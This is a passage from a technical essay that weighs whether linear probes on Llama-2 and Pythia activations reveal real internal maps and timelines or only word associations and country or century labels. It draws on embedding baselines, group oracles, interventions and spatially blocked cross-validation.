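For Llama-2-7B, removing the part of the activations that static embeddings could predict lowered R² from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for latitude and longitude, depending on the embedding. R² for year of death fell from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33. In Pythia-2.8B, R² for the coordinates fell from 0.76 and 0.79 to between 0.20 and 0.29. The subtraction removed a third or less of the variance in the activations but lowered the probes' R² by more than half.

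Two controls test whether the procedure itself causes the fall. The first removes random directions until the same share of variance is gone, to check whether any removal of that size would lower scores as much. The second repeats the three steps after giving each entity another entity's static vector, to check whether the regression would lower scores even with mismatched vectors. Scores hardly changed under either control, so the fall depends on the match between each name's activation and its own word vectors.

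Most of it, however, follows from scores that Barenholtz reports elsewhere. The residual is uncorrelated with the static vectors, so a probe on the residual can explain only variance that the static vectors leave unexplained. For least squares with no penalty and unlimited data,

$$R^2_{\text{after removal}} = R^2_{S,A} - R^2_{S}$$

where the first term on the right is the score of a probe that receives the static vectors and the activations together. This difference is Hewitt and colleagues' conditional gain, with the static vectors as the baseline.

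Joining the static vectors to the activations barely raises R², so the joint score for Llama-2-7B is about 0.88 on both coordinates. GloVe alone scores 0.47 on latitude and 0.53 on longitude, so the formula predicts 0.41 and 0.35 after GloVe is removed. With Word2Vec, it predicts 0.34 and 0.31. For year of death, it predicts 0.28 with GloVe and 0.36 with Word2Vec. These predictions are close to what Barenholtz measured. The formula also predicts the result of the shuffled control. Vectors assigned to the wrong entities have an R² of about zero, so removing them should not lower the score.

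A model with a perfect map would show a similar fall. If one direction in its activations gave every latitude exactly, the probe would score 1.0 before GloVe's prediction was removed and 0.53 after. The test subtracts whatever the two representations have in common, regardless of how the model learned it, so it can't show that Llama-2's geography consists of word associations.

GloVe also explains about half of the variance in latitude that Llama-2-7B's activations explain. The remaining 0.27 to 0.39 is substantial, and averaged word vectors do not explain it. Entity vectors would leave a smaller remainder. On the items they cover, they score 0.79 on latitude and Llama-2-7B scores 0.89, so the formula gives a remainder of at least 0.10. Barenholtz also points out that both representations identify an entity's country or century, which may account for much of what they share.

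### Projections of commercial embeddings

In a September 2026 preprint, *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues looked for the same signals in more recent models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI. These models turn a text into a single vector. Outside users receive only that vector, so researchers can't probe the layers.

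Their method replaces the trained regression with a few seed pairs. For latitude, a pair might consist of a far northern place and a far southern one. Subtracting the second vector from the first gives a direction, and adding up the differences for several pairs gives a more stable one:

$$d=\sum_{(p_1,p_2)} (p_1-p_2)$$

The score of any other text is the cosine similarity between its vector and d. Feuerstein and colleagues compare the ranking of these scores with the true order using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A random order gives a τ of 0 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

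With two seed pairs and Google's text-embedding-004, τ was 0.62 for the latitudes of a set of famous places and 0.80 for their longitudes, so about 81% and 90% of the pairs of places were in the right order. For State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019, three seed pairs gave a τ of 0.79 with Voyage AI's voyage-lite-01 and 0.59 with OpenAI's ada-002.

Using so few seeds is a strength, because a direction built from two pairs has almost no capacity to memorize. A flexible probe fitting noise is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results. But the evaluation has no conventional split between training and test sets. The authors leave the seed days out of the ranking for news articles, but don't say whether they also leave the seeds out for the speeches, where three pairs make up six of only about thirty texts. Any seeds left in the ranking would raise τ, because they helped to define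 the direction.

The main control uses news from May 2020 to October 2025, with one averaged vector per day. Feuerstein and colleagues chose seed days at random and assigned them to the early or late side without regard to their dates. They then repeated the random choice but kept the days in chronological order. The ordered seeds gave much higher correlations, so not just any direction in the space would sort the news by date. Like shuffled coordinates, this control can't exclude word associations, because ordinary changes in vocabulary would also produce a direction from early to late.

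The preprint includes no static embeddings and no spelling baseline. A suitable baseline would apply the same seed pairs to averaged GloVe or fastText vectors. This matters especially for the preprint's second set of places, well-known cities from Gurnee and Tegmark's world list, because the embedded strings include the country, as in "Manhattan, United States". A ranking by longitude could therefore depend largely on the country names.

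That experiment split the globe into three sections and built a separate direction for each. Longitudes from Tokyo eastward to Manhattan had a τ of 0.85, even though they cross from positive to negative values. The authors suggest that the model may represent longitude as a circle, but three separate straight lines are weak evidence for this, since each could sort the countries in its own section even if the model had no such circle.

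Feuerstein and colleagues found that a direction built from one period doesn't reliably order dates outside it, and they attribute the time signal to changes in topics and events rather than to an abstract axis of time. In preliminary tests, some signal remained after they masked years, events and people's names, but masking leaves in place the rest of a period's vocabulary, which static vectors would pick up.

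## Whether country and century labels explain the score

A probe could produce a world map from a model that contains only a label for each place's country. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this worry about their own results. They expect Llama-2 to have a nearly independent yes-or-no feature for each country, such as "is in France" or "is in Chile". A probe could multiply each feature by that country's latitude and add up the results, which would put every place at the centre of its country. The countries' relative positions would then come from the probe's training data rather than from the model. A probe could produce a timeline from century labels in the same way.

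Llama-2's activations contain readable country labels. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on Llama-2-7B's layer 7 activations. For cities outside the training set, the classifiers predicted the right country 78% of the time and the right continent 96% of the time.

### A map made from three labels

Suppose a model represents every town by three numbers that record only its country. The countries and coordinates here are invented.

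| Country | Activation of every town | Training average (latitude, longitude) | Test towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvia | 1, 0, 0 | 60, 10 | (57, 5) and (63, 15) |
| Belmark | 0, 1, 0 | 40, 100 | (37, 95) and (43, 105) |
| Corland | 0, 0, 1 | 20, −50 | (17, −55) and (23, −45) |

The least-squares weights for latitude are 60, 40 and 20, so both Arvian test towns are predicted to be at 60 degrees. Each of the six test towns is 3 degrees from its prediction, and the squared errors add up to 54. The squared distances of the true latitudes from their mean add up to 1,654, so held-out R² is 1 − 54/1,654, or 0.97. For longitude, held-out R² is 0.99.

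Any two countries are equally far apart in these activations, so the activations don't encode the countries' relative positions, such as Belmark lying between the other two in latitude. If Arvia and Belmark swapped locations and a researcher refitted the probe, the activations would stay the same and the scores would be about as high.

A random split puts towns from every country in the training data, so it can't reveal whether country labels explain the score. A country missing from that data would have no learned weight, which is why Gurnee and Tegmark also ran tests with whole countries held out.

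### How much of the variance lies between groups

The share of a target's variance that lies between groups is called η² (eta squared). If group g has n_g items with mean ȳ_g, and ȳ is the overall mean, then

$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{y}_g-\bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

In the example, the country averages account for 1,600 of the 1,654 squared degrees, so η² for latitude is 0.97. This is also the probe's R², because the training averages happen to equal the test averages.

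Barenholtz calculated η² for the released places and historical figures and compared the probes with group oracles. A group oracle is given each test item's true country or century and predicts that group's training average.

| Target | η² | Group oracle, R² | Llama-2-7B probe, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Longitude | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Year of death | 0.996 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

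Group labels would therefore be more than enough to produce the published scores, even if some of the labels were wrong. A predictor given the right country for 96% of places and a random country for the rest would have an R² of about 0.88 for latitude. For year of death, an oracle given only whether a person died before 500, from 500 to 1400, or after 1400 has an R² of 0.80, slightly above the Llama-2-7B probe.

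### Why a high oracle score proves little

A century label is the year of death, rounded, so it has to explain nearly all the variance. If deaths were spread evenly over 2,800 years, the share of variance left within 100-year bins would be

$$\left(\frac{100}{2{,}800}\right)^2 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. The real figures died closer together, with a standard deviation of roughly 450 years, and the same arithmetic then leaves about 0.4%. That matches the measured η² of 0.996. The century oracle's perfect score is therefore a fact about rounding, and it would be just as high if Llama-2 had never existed.

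The oracle for country labels is less trivial because these labels aren't made by rounding coordinates. If Barenholtz had randomly assigned the 6,690 test places to 273 groups (the number of country labels in the test set), η² would be about 0.04. The actual value is 0.96 because most countries are compact and small compared with the globe.

The country oracle shows that country labels are enough to produce a high R², but not that the model stores labels. A model with an accurate map would also score high, because it would get each country's average position right, and that is nearly all R² measures on this list. The two hypotheses make different predictions about the order of places within a country, because those places share a label but have different positions on a map.

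### Order within countries and centuries

The within-group correlation, which Barenholtz also used to compare probes of different widths, measures the order of places within a country. It is 1 for a perfect map and 0 for a predictor that uses only the country label, because that predictor gives every place in the country the same answer.

Knowledge of the country could account for all of Llama-2-7B's correlation within continents. The model scores 0.80 for latitude and 0.50 for longitude, while the country oracle scores 0.92 and 0.82. Within countries the correlations are much lower, at 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia-2.8B, and 0.06 and 0.05 for averaged GloVe vectors. Within centuries, no representation in this comparison scores above 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that the language models do better than word vectors mostly because they place items in the right group.

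A low within-group correlation doesn't by itself favour labels, because any error that is large compared with the group will scramble the order inside it. Suppose that a model has a real map or timeline, but a blurred one. Each prediction is the true value, shrunk towards the mean as a regression normally does, plus noise of the same size everywhere. The within-group correlation should then be

$$r_{\text{within}}=\sqrt{\frac{R^2(1-\eta^2)}{R^2(1-\eta^2)+(1-R^2)}}$$

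The numerator reflects real differences within groups, and the 1 − R² in the denominator reflects noise. This table compares Barenholtz's measurements with the correlations the formula gives for a blurred map or timeline with the same R².

| Representation | Latitude: measured, blurred map | Longitude: measured, blurred map | Year of death: measured, blurred timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.06, 0.19 | 0.05, 0.18 | 0.05, 0.06 |
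| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.32 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35, 0.48 | 0.23, 0.42 | 0.12, 0.12 |

For year of death, the within-century correlations are almost exactly what a continuous timeline read with random error would give. The Llama-2-7B probe has a root-mean-square error of about 210 years, so it could hardly put people who died in the same century in order, however the model represents dates. The within-century results are therefore no evidence for century labels and add nothing to what R² already shows.

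The results for places are more informative. All the measured correlations fall well short of those expected from a blurred map, so the probes are worse at placing towns within a country than their overall accuracy suggests. This supports the idea that much of what they read is country membership. The assumption of uniform noise is crude, but noise that moved whole countries together would raise the expected correlations further, because it wouldn't change the order of towns within each country.

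### When averaging away detail raises the score

Barenholtz also replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the item's true country. This raised R² for every representation, even though it removed all predicted differences within countries. For Llama-2-7B, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Averaging by century raised R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94.

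For latitude, the probe leaves 12% of the variance unexplained before the replacement and 7% after it. About 4 of those 7 points are real variation within countries, and the other 3 come from errors in the country averages. Errors within countries therefore account for about 9 of the original 12 points. A predictor that gave every place the true average latitude of its country would leave only about 4% of the variance unexplained.

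The probe's distinctions between places in the same country therefore make its predictions less accurate overall. Its predictions for a country's towns are spread about one and a half times as widely as the towns themselves. Some of this spread presumably comes from towns that the probe places in or near the wrong country. The replacement corrects these errors because it uses the true country, so a probe could not achieve the same gain on its own.

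### Removing country and century from the activations

Barenholtz also removed the labels from the activations, using the same procedure as for static embeddings but with each item's country or century in place of its word vectors. With a light ridge penalty, this amounts to subtracting the average activation of a country's training places from the activation of every place in that country, then fitting a new probe to what remains.

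The subtraction removes between a fifth and a quarter of the variance in the activations for places, and less than 4% for historical figures, where the labels are centuries. In both models, it lowers R² to 0.01 or less for latitude, longitude and year of death.

The fall would happen with any model, so it isn't strong support for the label hypothesis. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at a label exactly when every class has the same average activation. A linear probe's average output is then the same for every class too. After the subtraction, a latitude probe must give Norway and Kenya the same average latitude, and a probe's R² can't exceed the share of variance within countries, which is about 0.04 for latitude and 0.03 for longitude.

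A model with a perfect map would fail this test, just as it would fail the removal of word vectors. Suppose that each town's activation in the invented example contained its exact latitude. Subtracting the country average would leave +3 for the northern town in each country and −3 for the southern one, so the best possible R² for the towns' actual latitudes would be 54/1,654, or 0.03. The procedure removes the differences between countries whether they come from labels or from positions, but only for linear probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a preprint, warns that a nonlinear predictor may still recover a label after a linear erasure.

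The informative result is the order within countries, which improves.

| Activations | Llama-2-7B, within countries (latitude / longitude) | Llama-2-7B, within centuries | Pythia-2.8B, within countries (latitude / longitude) | Pythia-2.8B, within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Group removed | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Group and static structure removed | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.00 |
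| Group and random directions removed | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.09 |

The R² of 0.01 and the correlation of 0.55 are consistent. Squaring 0.55 gives 0.30, so the new probe can account for about 30% of the variance in latitude within countries. But only 4% of the total variance is within countries, and 30% of 4% is about 1%.

### Why the refitted probe orders places better

Ridge regression minimizes the total squared error, and 96% of the variance in latitude is between countries. The first probe therefore mostly uses weights that separate countries well, even if they add scatter within each country.

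As an example, suppose each activation contains two useful numbers. The first is the average latitude of the town's country plus a random error with a standard deviation of 7 degrees. The second is the town's exact distance north or south of that average, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The country averages have a standard deviation of 24.5 degrees, so η² is 0.96.

A probe for latitude uses both numbers and has an R² of 0.93. Its within-country correlation is only 0.61, because the error in the first number varies from town to town and scrambles their order. After the country averages are removed, the first number contains only error, so the refitted probe gives it no weight. R² then drops to 0.04, but the within-country correlation rises to 1 because the activations already contained exact positions within countries.

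The improvement on real activations also comes from the new weights. Subtracting the same vector from the activations of all the towns in a country shifts their predictions by the same amount, which doesn't change the within-country correlation. Using the true country of each test item therefore doesn't improve the refitted probe's score on this measure. Barenholtz's procedure is nearly the same as fitting a regression with a separate constant for each country, so the weights can fit the differences within countries.

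The low correlations of 0.35 and 0.23 therefore underestimate what Llama-2-7B's activations contain about positions within countries. This weakens the apparent support for the label explanation from the comparison with a blurred map, because that comparison used the original probe. For historical figures, however, refitting hardly improves the order within centuries, so a linear probe can read very little about the exact year from these activations.

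### What the order within countries could come from

If Llama-2 stored only country labels, removing them would leave nothing, and the within-country correlation would be about zero. The results rule out that strict version of the hypothesis, as do Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for United States places. Those places all have the same country label, so the label can't distinguish them, but the Llama-2-7B probe still has an R² of 0.80.

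Labels for smaller areas could still explain both results. A probe can learn a latitude for each American state, as it can for each country, and many names on the world list contain a state or province. Garg's spelling baseline reaches 0.46 on the United States list, so text in the names accounts for over half of the R² of 0.80 on that list. Barenholtz did not analyse that list, so he reports no state oracle or within-state correlation to compare with the national ones.

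His last removal gives a partial answer. He first subtracted from the averaged word vectors whatever country or century could predict, leaving the static structure that goes beyond group membership. He then removed from the remaining activations whatever this structure could predict. Llama-2-7B's correlations within countries fell to 0.46 and 0.39 (third row of the table). Removing random directions with the same share of variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52, and the 95% intervals for the differences exclude zero.

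Word associations thus overlap with some of Llama-2's ordering of places within countries. Removing this overlap leaves about 70% of the squared within-country correlation for latitude and a little over half for longitude. The weak ordering within centuries almost disappears. Using vectors for the correct Wikipedia articles might have removed more. On the items they cover, a probe on those vectors has a within-country correlation of 0.25 for latitude, compared with 0.36 for Llama-2-7B.

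Gurnee and Tegmark concede that their tests don't rule out a hierarchy of yes-or-no membership features whose boundaries differ from those of countries and decades. They conjecture something between labels and coordinates, a "discretized hierarchical mesh" in which the model represents each place as a combination of its nearest reference points at several levels of detail. With enough levels, membership features can specify a position as precisely as coordinates do. It would be hard to distinguish the two with a linear probe on ordinary data.

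### Changing the country inside the model

If Llama-2 worked out a city's coordinates from its country label, changing the label should change the coordinates it gives. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of change on Llama-2-7B. They asked the model for a fact about one city, such as Paris, and replaced part of the activation at the last token of the city's name with the same part from a run on another city, such as Tokyo. If that part controls only the country, the model's answer about the country should change from France to Japan, but its answers about continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone should still be those for Paris.

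Huang and colleagues used training to find a suitable part and tested it on other cities. When they trained it only to change the country, it did so in 84% of cases, but the other five attributes kept their values only 30% of the time. When they also trained it to preserve the other five, it changed the country in 66% of cases, and the others kept their values in an average of 83%. Even if continent, language and time zone had never changed, latitude and longitude must have kept their values in at least 57% of cases on average.

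Llama-2-7B can often state the original city's coordinates after its country has changed. This is causal evidence against the simplest label account, but it is limited. The swap takes place at layer 16, halfway through the model, and earlier layers may already have used the country to look up the coordinates. The test covers 800 cities whose attributes the model usually gets right, and it measures the numbers the model writes, which may not depend on the direction that a coordinate probe reads. A model could also have memorized a latitude for each famous city without having an internal map.

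### Labels that resemble their neighbours

The label hypothesis also assumes that the country features are unrelated to one another, as in the invented example. In the preprint *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this. They show that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them. They prove that such regularities arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a smooth curve in word-embedding models. They offer the same explanation for why linear probes can decode the coordinates of cities, and report that their predictions match the geometry in large language models.

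Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, which is the most direct evidence for the arrangement, and it still persisted with a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to an underlying variable, such as the time of year, that also affects how the months occur with other words.

If countries follow the same pattern, the features for France and Belgium resemble each other more than either resembles the feature for Chile, and some of the geometry is in the model rather than added by the probe. That geometry could be a rough map even if it came entirely from word associations. A probe trained without any French places could then estimate their locations from their resemblance to Belgian and Spanish ones, which it couldn't do if the country labels were independent of each other.

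## Holding out whole regions and periods

A block holdout tests whether a probe can place a country or period that is missing from its training data. The researcher removes every item in the block, fits the probe on the rest and scores it on the removed items. A probe that relied on unrelated country labels would have no basis for placing them. A random split is much easier, because a test town in France has many other French towns in the training data.

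### Why neighbours make a random split easy

Ecologists ran into the same difficulty when they mapped forests. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to estimate the forest biomass of about 60,000 1-km squares. They trained a model to predict biomass from nine satellite variables and 27 environmental ones, such as climate and slope. They scored it by cross-validation, which divides the items into folds and holds out each fold in turn. With ten random folds, R² was 0.53.

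They then grouped the squares into 44 clusters and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14. The typical error was 77.5 tonnes per hectare, hardly better than the 82 tonnes from always predicting the training mean.

Squares up to about 120 km apart tend to have similar biomass, so almost every randomly chosen test square had training squares nearby with similar biomass. The satellite and environmental variables also vary smoothly across the map, and Ploton and colleagues could predict a square's coordinates from them with an error of about 25 km. The model could therefore infer roughly where a square was and use the biomass of its neighbours as the prediction, even if the variables had little to do with biomass. A model given only the coordinates did about as well.

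Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, describe the same weakness in data from successive years, from animals in the same herd and from related species. In their simulations and case studies, random folds underestimated the error, and blocked folds came closer to it.

### Blocks and buffers

Even when a researcher holds out all of France, Belgian and Swiss towns a few kilometres from the border stay in the training data. To exclude such towns, the researcher can add a buffer, which removes all training items within a chosen distance of any test item.

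Ploton and colleagues tested one square at a time and widened the buffer around it from 0 to 150 km. R² was 0.50 without a buffer, about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and practically zero beyond 100 km. Scores at a range of distances are more informative than a single blocked score because they show how close the training data has to be for the model to work.

Buffers also shrink the training set, which could lower the score on its own. Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues controlled for this in their 2026 preprint, *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*. For every buffer distance, they fitted a second model after removing as many training parcels at random as the buffer had removed. Removing half the parcels at random lowered the score by less than 0.04, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.21 is no skill.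 The buffered models' scores fell steadily below those of the controls until the buffer reached 8 to 10 km, then levelled off, so proximity to training parcels explained most of the loss.

The buffer also shrank the advantage of features from TESSERA, a neural network trained on satellite data, over conventional satellite features. The advantage was 0.08 without a buffer. With a 10 km buffer it was 0.04, and the 95% interval included zero.

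In the July 2026 preprint *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response*, Ben-David predicted what share of households in each of 71,076 US census tracts did not mail back their 2010 census form. The preprint reports typical errors, in percentage points, for both random and blocked holdouts.

| Model | Random folds | Whole regions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on the tract's own characteristics | 4.96 | 5.16 |
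| Spatial error model, which also uses neighbouring tracts' errors | 3.92 | 5.05 |

The spatial model leads by a percentage point when its neighbours are available and by a tenth of a point when they aren't. Ben-David treats the difference between a model's two errors as a measure of how much it relies on neighbours, and recommends reporting both errors.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021) that blocking can make a map look less accurate than it is. They recommend checking the map at locations drawn by probability sampling, which gives a valid estimate without any adjustment for similarity between neighbours. Their objection is sound if the aim is to measure the accuracy of a finished map, because many of the places on it lie near a training point. Often no probability sample exists, and Nowosad, Meyer and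 colleagues (2026) write in a preprint that there is still no agreement on what to do then.

A random split is a valid test of how well a coordinate probe predicts another place from the same list, but it can't show whether the arrangement of countries came from the model or from the coordinates used to train the probe. Testing that requires holding out whole countries.

### When location is the target

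Holding out a region is a harsher test for a coordinate probe than for a model that predicts forest biomass. Forests in different regions may have the same biomass, so the biomass model has probably seen values similar to those in the held-out region. But holding out the Americas removes nearly every longitude between 35 and 170 degrees west, so a coordinate probe has to predict values far outside the range it was fitted on.

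Roberts and colleagues warn about a similar effect in ecology. If blocks follow a climate gradient, holding out one block can remove a whole range of temperatures from the training data. The score on that block then measures extrapolation, even if the researcher wanted to measure interpolation.

A single holdout can also require extrapolation in one coordinate but not the other. If the Americas are held out, the training data still includes Spanish, Turkish and Chinese towns at 40 degrees north, so a probe has to extrapolate to predict Denver's longitude but not its latitude.

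A preprint on reading location from satellite embeddings illustrates the problem. In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted the coordinates of 284 European solar farms from vectors that neural networks compute from satellite measurements. They chose solar farms because these look much the same everywhere, and they always put farms within 25 km of each other in the same fold. Ridge regression on vectors from the AlphaEarth network gave a mean error of 180 km, compared with 1,350 km for random guesses within the range of the training farms.

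They also held out whole countries. Across three kinds of predictor, AlphaEarth's error was 157 to 189 km for the United Kingdom, which lies between Ireland, France and the Netherlands. For Romania, far to the east of the other seven countries, it was 884 to 1,515 km. The dataset has only two Romanian farms, so this comparison is only illustrative. Spain has 231 of the 284 farms, so holding it out leaves only 53 for training.

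### Why a noisy feature puts a missing block too close to the mean

Even a model with a real longitude feature would misplace a held-out block if the feature were noisy. Suppose one number in the activations equals a place's true longitude plus random noise. Its reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the true longitude:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{longitude}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{longitude}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

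If the training longitudes have a standard deviation of 60 degrees and the noise in the feature has a standard deviation of 30, reliability is 3,600/4,500, or 0.8. Least squares then gives the feature a slope of 0.8, so a place whose feature is 100 degrees above the training mean is predicted to be only 80 degrees above it.

Shrinking predictions toward the training mean is right for new places like those in the training data, because an extreme feature value is partly noise and the true longitude is usually less extreme. On a random split, the probe has an R² of 0.8. But suppose the held-out places form a block centred 100 degrees from the training mean. The noise averages out across the block, so the average feature value is also 100 degrees from the mean. The average prediction is only 80 degrees from it, so the probe places the block 20 degrees too close to the mean.

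More training data wouldn't help, because the slope of 0.8 is correct for the training population. A ridge penalty would move the block's predicted position even closer to the mean. The prediction would still be on the correct side of the mean, and if several blocks were held out in turn, their predicted positions would tend to keep the right order.

### One country or century at a time

Gurnee and Tegmark held out one block at a time and averaged the proximity error (lower is better) over all blocks in a dataset. The "ordinary" columns give the error on test items from the same blocks when the probe also trained on other items from those blocks.

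| Dataset | Block | 7B, ordinary | 7B, held out | 70B, ordinary | 70B, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States places | State | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.331 | 0.473 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
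| Headlines | Year | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for countries more than doubles but stays well below 0.5, the error of random predictions. For boroughs it comes close to 0.5. The error for periods barely changes, rising by only 0.004 for centuries in both models.

Scale helps less on held-out states than on ordinary test places. Going from 7B to 70B lowers the ordinary error on United States places by 0.023, but the held-out error by only 0.004. Much of the larger model's advantage on these places seems to depend on training the probe on places from the same state. The dated lists don't show this pattern. On headlines, for example, the larger model's error is 0.076 lower on ordinary test items and 0.064 lower on held-out years.

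Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted the predictions for each held-out country and state. The probe tended to put them in the right direction but not in the right place. They call this "weak evidence" that the probe reads features the model has learned but memorizes the conversion from the model's coordinates to degrees.

As the shrinkage example shows, a real but noisy map could produce this pattern. Resemblance between neighbours could also produce it. If French towns share features with Belgian and Spanish ones, the probe will place France somewhere in western Europe, whether those features are coordinates or associations with Catholicism, wine and the euro. The result is evidence against the probe relying on unrelated country labels, but it doesn't distinguish a map from a set of overlapping regional associations.

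A score of 0.5 is also an easy benchmark, which a prediction drawn at random from the others would reach on average. A probe that put every held-out country at the mean of its training data would beat it for countries near the mean, without using the activations.

The century result is also limited because removing one century has little effect on the fit. The gap is narrower than the Llama-2-7B probe's usual error of about 210 years, and dated figures remain on both sides of it.

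### Whole continents at a time

Barenholtz used much larger blocks. He held out each of five continents in turn and, separately, each of five periods with about equal numbers of historical figures. For the language models, he fixed the layer at 19, about 60% of the way up Llama-2-7B.

These are the median errors for places in degrees, latitude first and then longitude. The last two rows give R² instead.

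| Held-out continent | GloVe, averaged | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 / 32.9 | 17.5 / 25.8 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 18.9 / 142.3 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 9.0 / 63.2 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 39.7 / 26.0 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 45.4 / 181.0 | 54.4 / 147.8 |
| Pooled R², continents held out | −0.52 / −0.89 | −0.31 / −0.74 | −0.22 / −0.64 |
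| R², random split | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

When whole regions are held out, Llama-2-7B's R² falls from 0.89 on both coordinates to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. It isn't consistently better than GloVe, which has smaller errors on both coordinates for the Americas. Vectors for the correct Wikipedia articles had an R² of −0.03 for latitude, better than Llama-2-7B, and −0.68 for longitude, but Barenholtz could score them only on places that have such a vector.

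### Computing R² when whole groups are missing

Barenholtz doesn't report R² for single continents, because R² divides the squared error by the variance of the items being scored. If the towns of a held-out country have latitudes with a standard deviation of 2 degrees and the probe misses each by 4 degrees, R² for that country is 1 − 16/4, or −3. The same error would give a high R² for towns from around the world, because their latitudes vary much more.

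He instead pools the predictions from all five fits and computes R² once:

$$R^2_{\text{pooled}}=1-\frac{\sum_g\sum_{i\in g}\left(y_i-\hat{y}_i^{(-g)}\right)^2}{\sum_i\left(y_i-\bar{y}\right)^2}$$

Here the prediction for item i comes from the probe trained without i's group g, and ȳ is the mean over all the groups. The denominator now measures the spread of the whole dataset, so an error of 4 degrees counts the same in every country.

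With pooling, however, a probe that has learned nothing can score below zero. An R² of zero means that the probe did as well as always predicting ȳ, but ȳ includes the held-out group, which the probe was not trained on. Suppose five equally large blocks lie at 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400, with no spread inside them. The overall mean is 200. With the block at 0 held out, the mean of the rest is 250, so predicting the training mean gives an error of 250 instead of 200. Over all five blocks, the squared errors of such predictions average 31,250, while the variance is 20,000. The pooled R² is therefore about −0.56.

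Barenholtz's results should likewise be compared with a score below zero. With rough average positions for the five continents (such as 85 degrees west for the Americas and 145 degrees east for Oceania), guessing the training mean gives a pooled R² of about −0.4 for latitude and −0.7 for longitude. By this estimate, Llama-2-7B does somewhat better than a constant guess on latitude and about the same on longitude, while GloVe does worse on both.

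### A missing middle is easier than a missing end

These are the results for historical figures, with median errors in years.

| Held-out years of death | GloVe, averaged | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to AD 1150 | 644 | 538 | 509 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 174 | 191 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 156 | 137 | 108 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 183 | 133 | 97 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 398 | 328 | 337 |
| Pooled R², periods held out | −0.11 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
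| R², random split | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The three middle periods have training data before and after them, so the probe has to interpolate across a gap. For the earliest and latest periods, it has to extrapolate beyond the range of its training data, and the large errors occur there. Llama-2-7B's median errors in the middle periods are 97 to 133 years, close to its median error of 101 years over all figures on a random split.

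A probe can have a low error on a held-out period simply because the period lies near the training mean. The mean year of death is roughly 1430, judging from the block boundaries and the overall spread. Always guessing that year would miss a typical figure from 1386 to 1599 by only about 80 years, a smaller error than that of any of the probes. For 1600 to 1814, the same guess would miss by about 350 years, compared with 97 for the Llama-2-7B probe. This is good evidence that the model's activations order periods in a way that generalizes across a two-century gap.

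GloVe also partly passes this test. Its error for the figures from 1600 to 1814 is 183 years, about half that of a constant guess. So averaging fixed word vectors can help date a held-out period, presumably because its names share features with names from the periods before and after it. The same gradual change in vocabulary might explain some of Llama-2's success on held-out centuries.

The pooled scores look better when compared with a constant guess instead of with zero. If a little over four fifths of the variance in year of death lies between the five periods, the constant guess scores about −0.45. Even GloVe's −0.11 is then clearly better than the constant guess, and Llama-2-7B's 0.19 is much better.

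### How the two studies fit together

Gurnee and Tegmark found that held-out performance was "clearly better than random", while Barenholtz found that no representation he tested generalized well. These results are compatible because the tests differ in three ways.

The size of the held-out blocks probably matters most. When a single country is held out, its neighbours are usually still in the training data, and averaging over countries gives Luxembourg as much weight as the United States. Holding out a continent removes those neighbours too, except the ones across a continental boundary. Likewise, holding out a century leaves a gap about half as wide as holding out one of Barenholtz's middle periods, and the probe has to extrapolate only for the earliest and latest centuries.

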